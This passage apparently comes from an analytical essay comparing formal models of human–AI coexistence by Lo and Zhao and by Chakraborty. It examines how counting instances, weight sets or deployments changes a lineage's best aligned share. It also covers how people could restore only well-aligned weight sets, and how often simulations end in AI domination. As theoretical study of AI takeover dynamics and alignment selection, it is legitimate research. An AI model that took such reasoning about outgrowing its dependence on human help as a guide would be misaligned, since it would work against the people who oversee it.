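If instances fail because of a fault in their shared weights, developers can repair one file and send it to every machine that needs it. If the chips have no power or the operator has no money, repairing the file doesn't help, and each instance needs its own share of the resources that people can provide. Lo and Zhao assume in one part of their paper that a fixed amount of human help must be divided among all the instances, and in another that a repair such as a software patch serves every instance that depends on it.

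The choice matters because a lineage benefits less from human help when that help is spread thinly. Suppose people can provide enough help to restore 1,000 instances, AI's own recovery, h_A, is 0.01, and the other values are unchanged.

| AI instances | Best aligned share if help is spread over instances | Best aligned share if one repair serves every copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 49% | 49% |
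| 20,000 | 31% | 49% |
| 50,000 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 60,000 | 0% | 49% |

If one repair serves every copy, growth in the number of instances no longer removes the reason to help people. The limit may then be the number of weight sets that need separate repairs. A developer that released hundreds of fine-tuned versions, each with its own fault, could spread human help just as thinly without running more instances.

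Restoring whole weight sets also makes it harder to reward the right behaviour. People who restore a weight set bring back all its instances, including those that helped no one, so they can choose only between weight sets. Suppose they restore a weight set with a probability equal to its aligned share, and AI can't recover by itself. After each shock, half the instances of a half-aligned lineage return in Lo and Zhao's version, whereas in the recount either all of them return or none do, with equal chances. With a shock in 5 percent of generations, the weight set has a 92 percent chance of being permanently lost within 100 generations. Lo and Zhao's equations leave out this risk because they treat every lineage as large enough for chance to average out.

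A stricter rule could support more alignment than the 50 percent that was best in the original example. If people reliably restored only weight sets with an aligned share of at least 80 percent, a lineage unable to recover by itself would have to reach that level or disappear at the first shock. People would have to measure a weight set's behaviour accurately and refuse to restore a useful model that fell short.

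### Chakraborty's fixed number of agents

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also models people and AI as depending on each other, but without births or deaths, so the numbers of people, n, and AI agents, m, are fixed. Each person or agent has levels of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI agent also has a level of development. These levels change as people and agents supply what the other side needs, while conflict and governance limit these levels.

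An agent in this model could be an instance or a deployment. If a company started another million copies, the model would have to represent them either as a larger m, though the equations keep m fixed, or as further development of the existing agents. Chakraborty uses an even larger unit when discussing governance, a "sociotechnical stack" that includes training data, deployment policies, human operators and institutional rules.

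Whether a modeller counts instances or deployments can change the model's conclusions. Chakraborty proves that there is a single stable outcome if self-limitation, governance and conflict penalties together outweigh the strength of mutual support. If every person has a link of the same strength, w, with every agent, and agents don't support one another, the strength of mutual support is proportional to w√(nm). If a modeller replaces one deployment with its 100 instances and gives each instance the same links the deployment had, this measure rises tenfold and the proof may no longer apply, even though only the counting has changed. Dividing each link by 100 would keep the total benefit to people the same, but each instance would receive only a hundredth of the human support that the deployment had.

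Chakraborty's simulations avoid this problem by replacing the individual agents with four totals or averages: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. In a grid of starting values for AI development and governance, 52.5 percent of the combinations led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination, and 7 percent to a state with little benefit to either side. High initial AI development was the main cause of domination. Development could be high because of a few very capable systems or many ordinary ones, and the simulations don't distinguish the two. Lo and Zhao's model separates the number of instances from their behaviour, so it can represent a population of AI systems that becomes more dangerous to people only because it grows.
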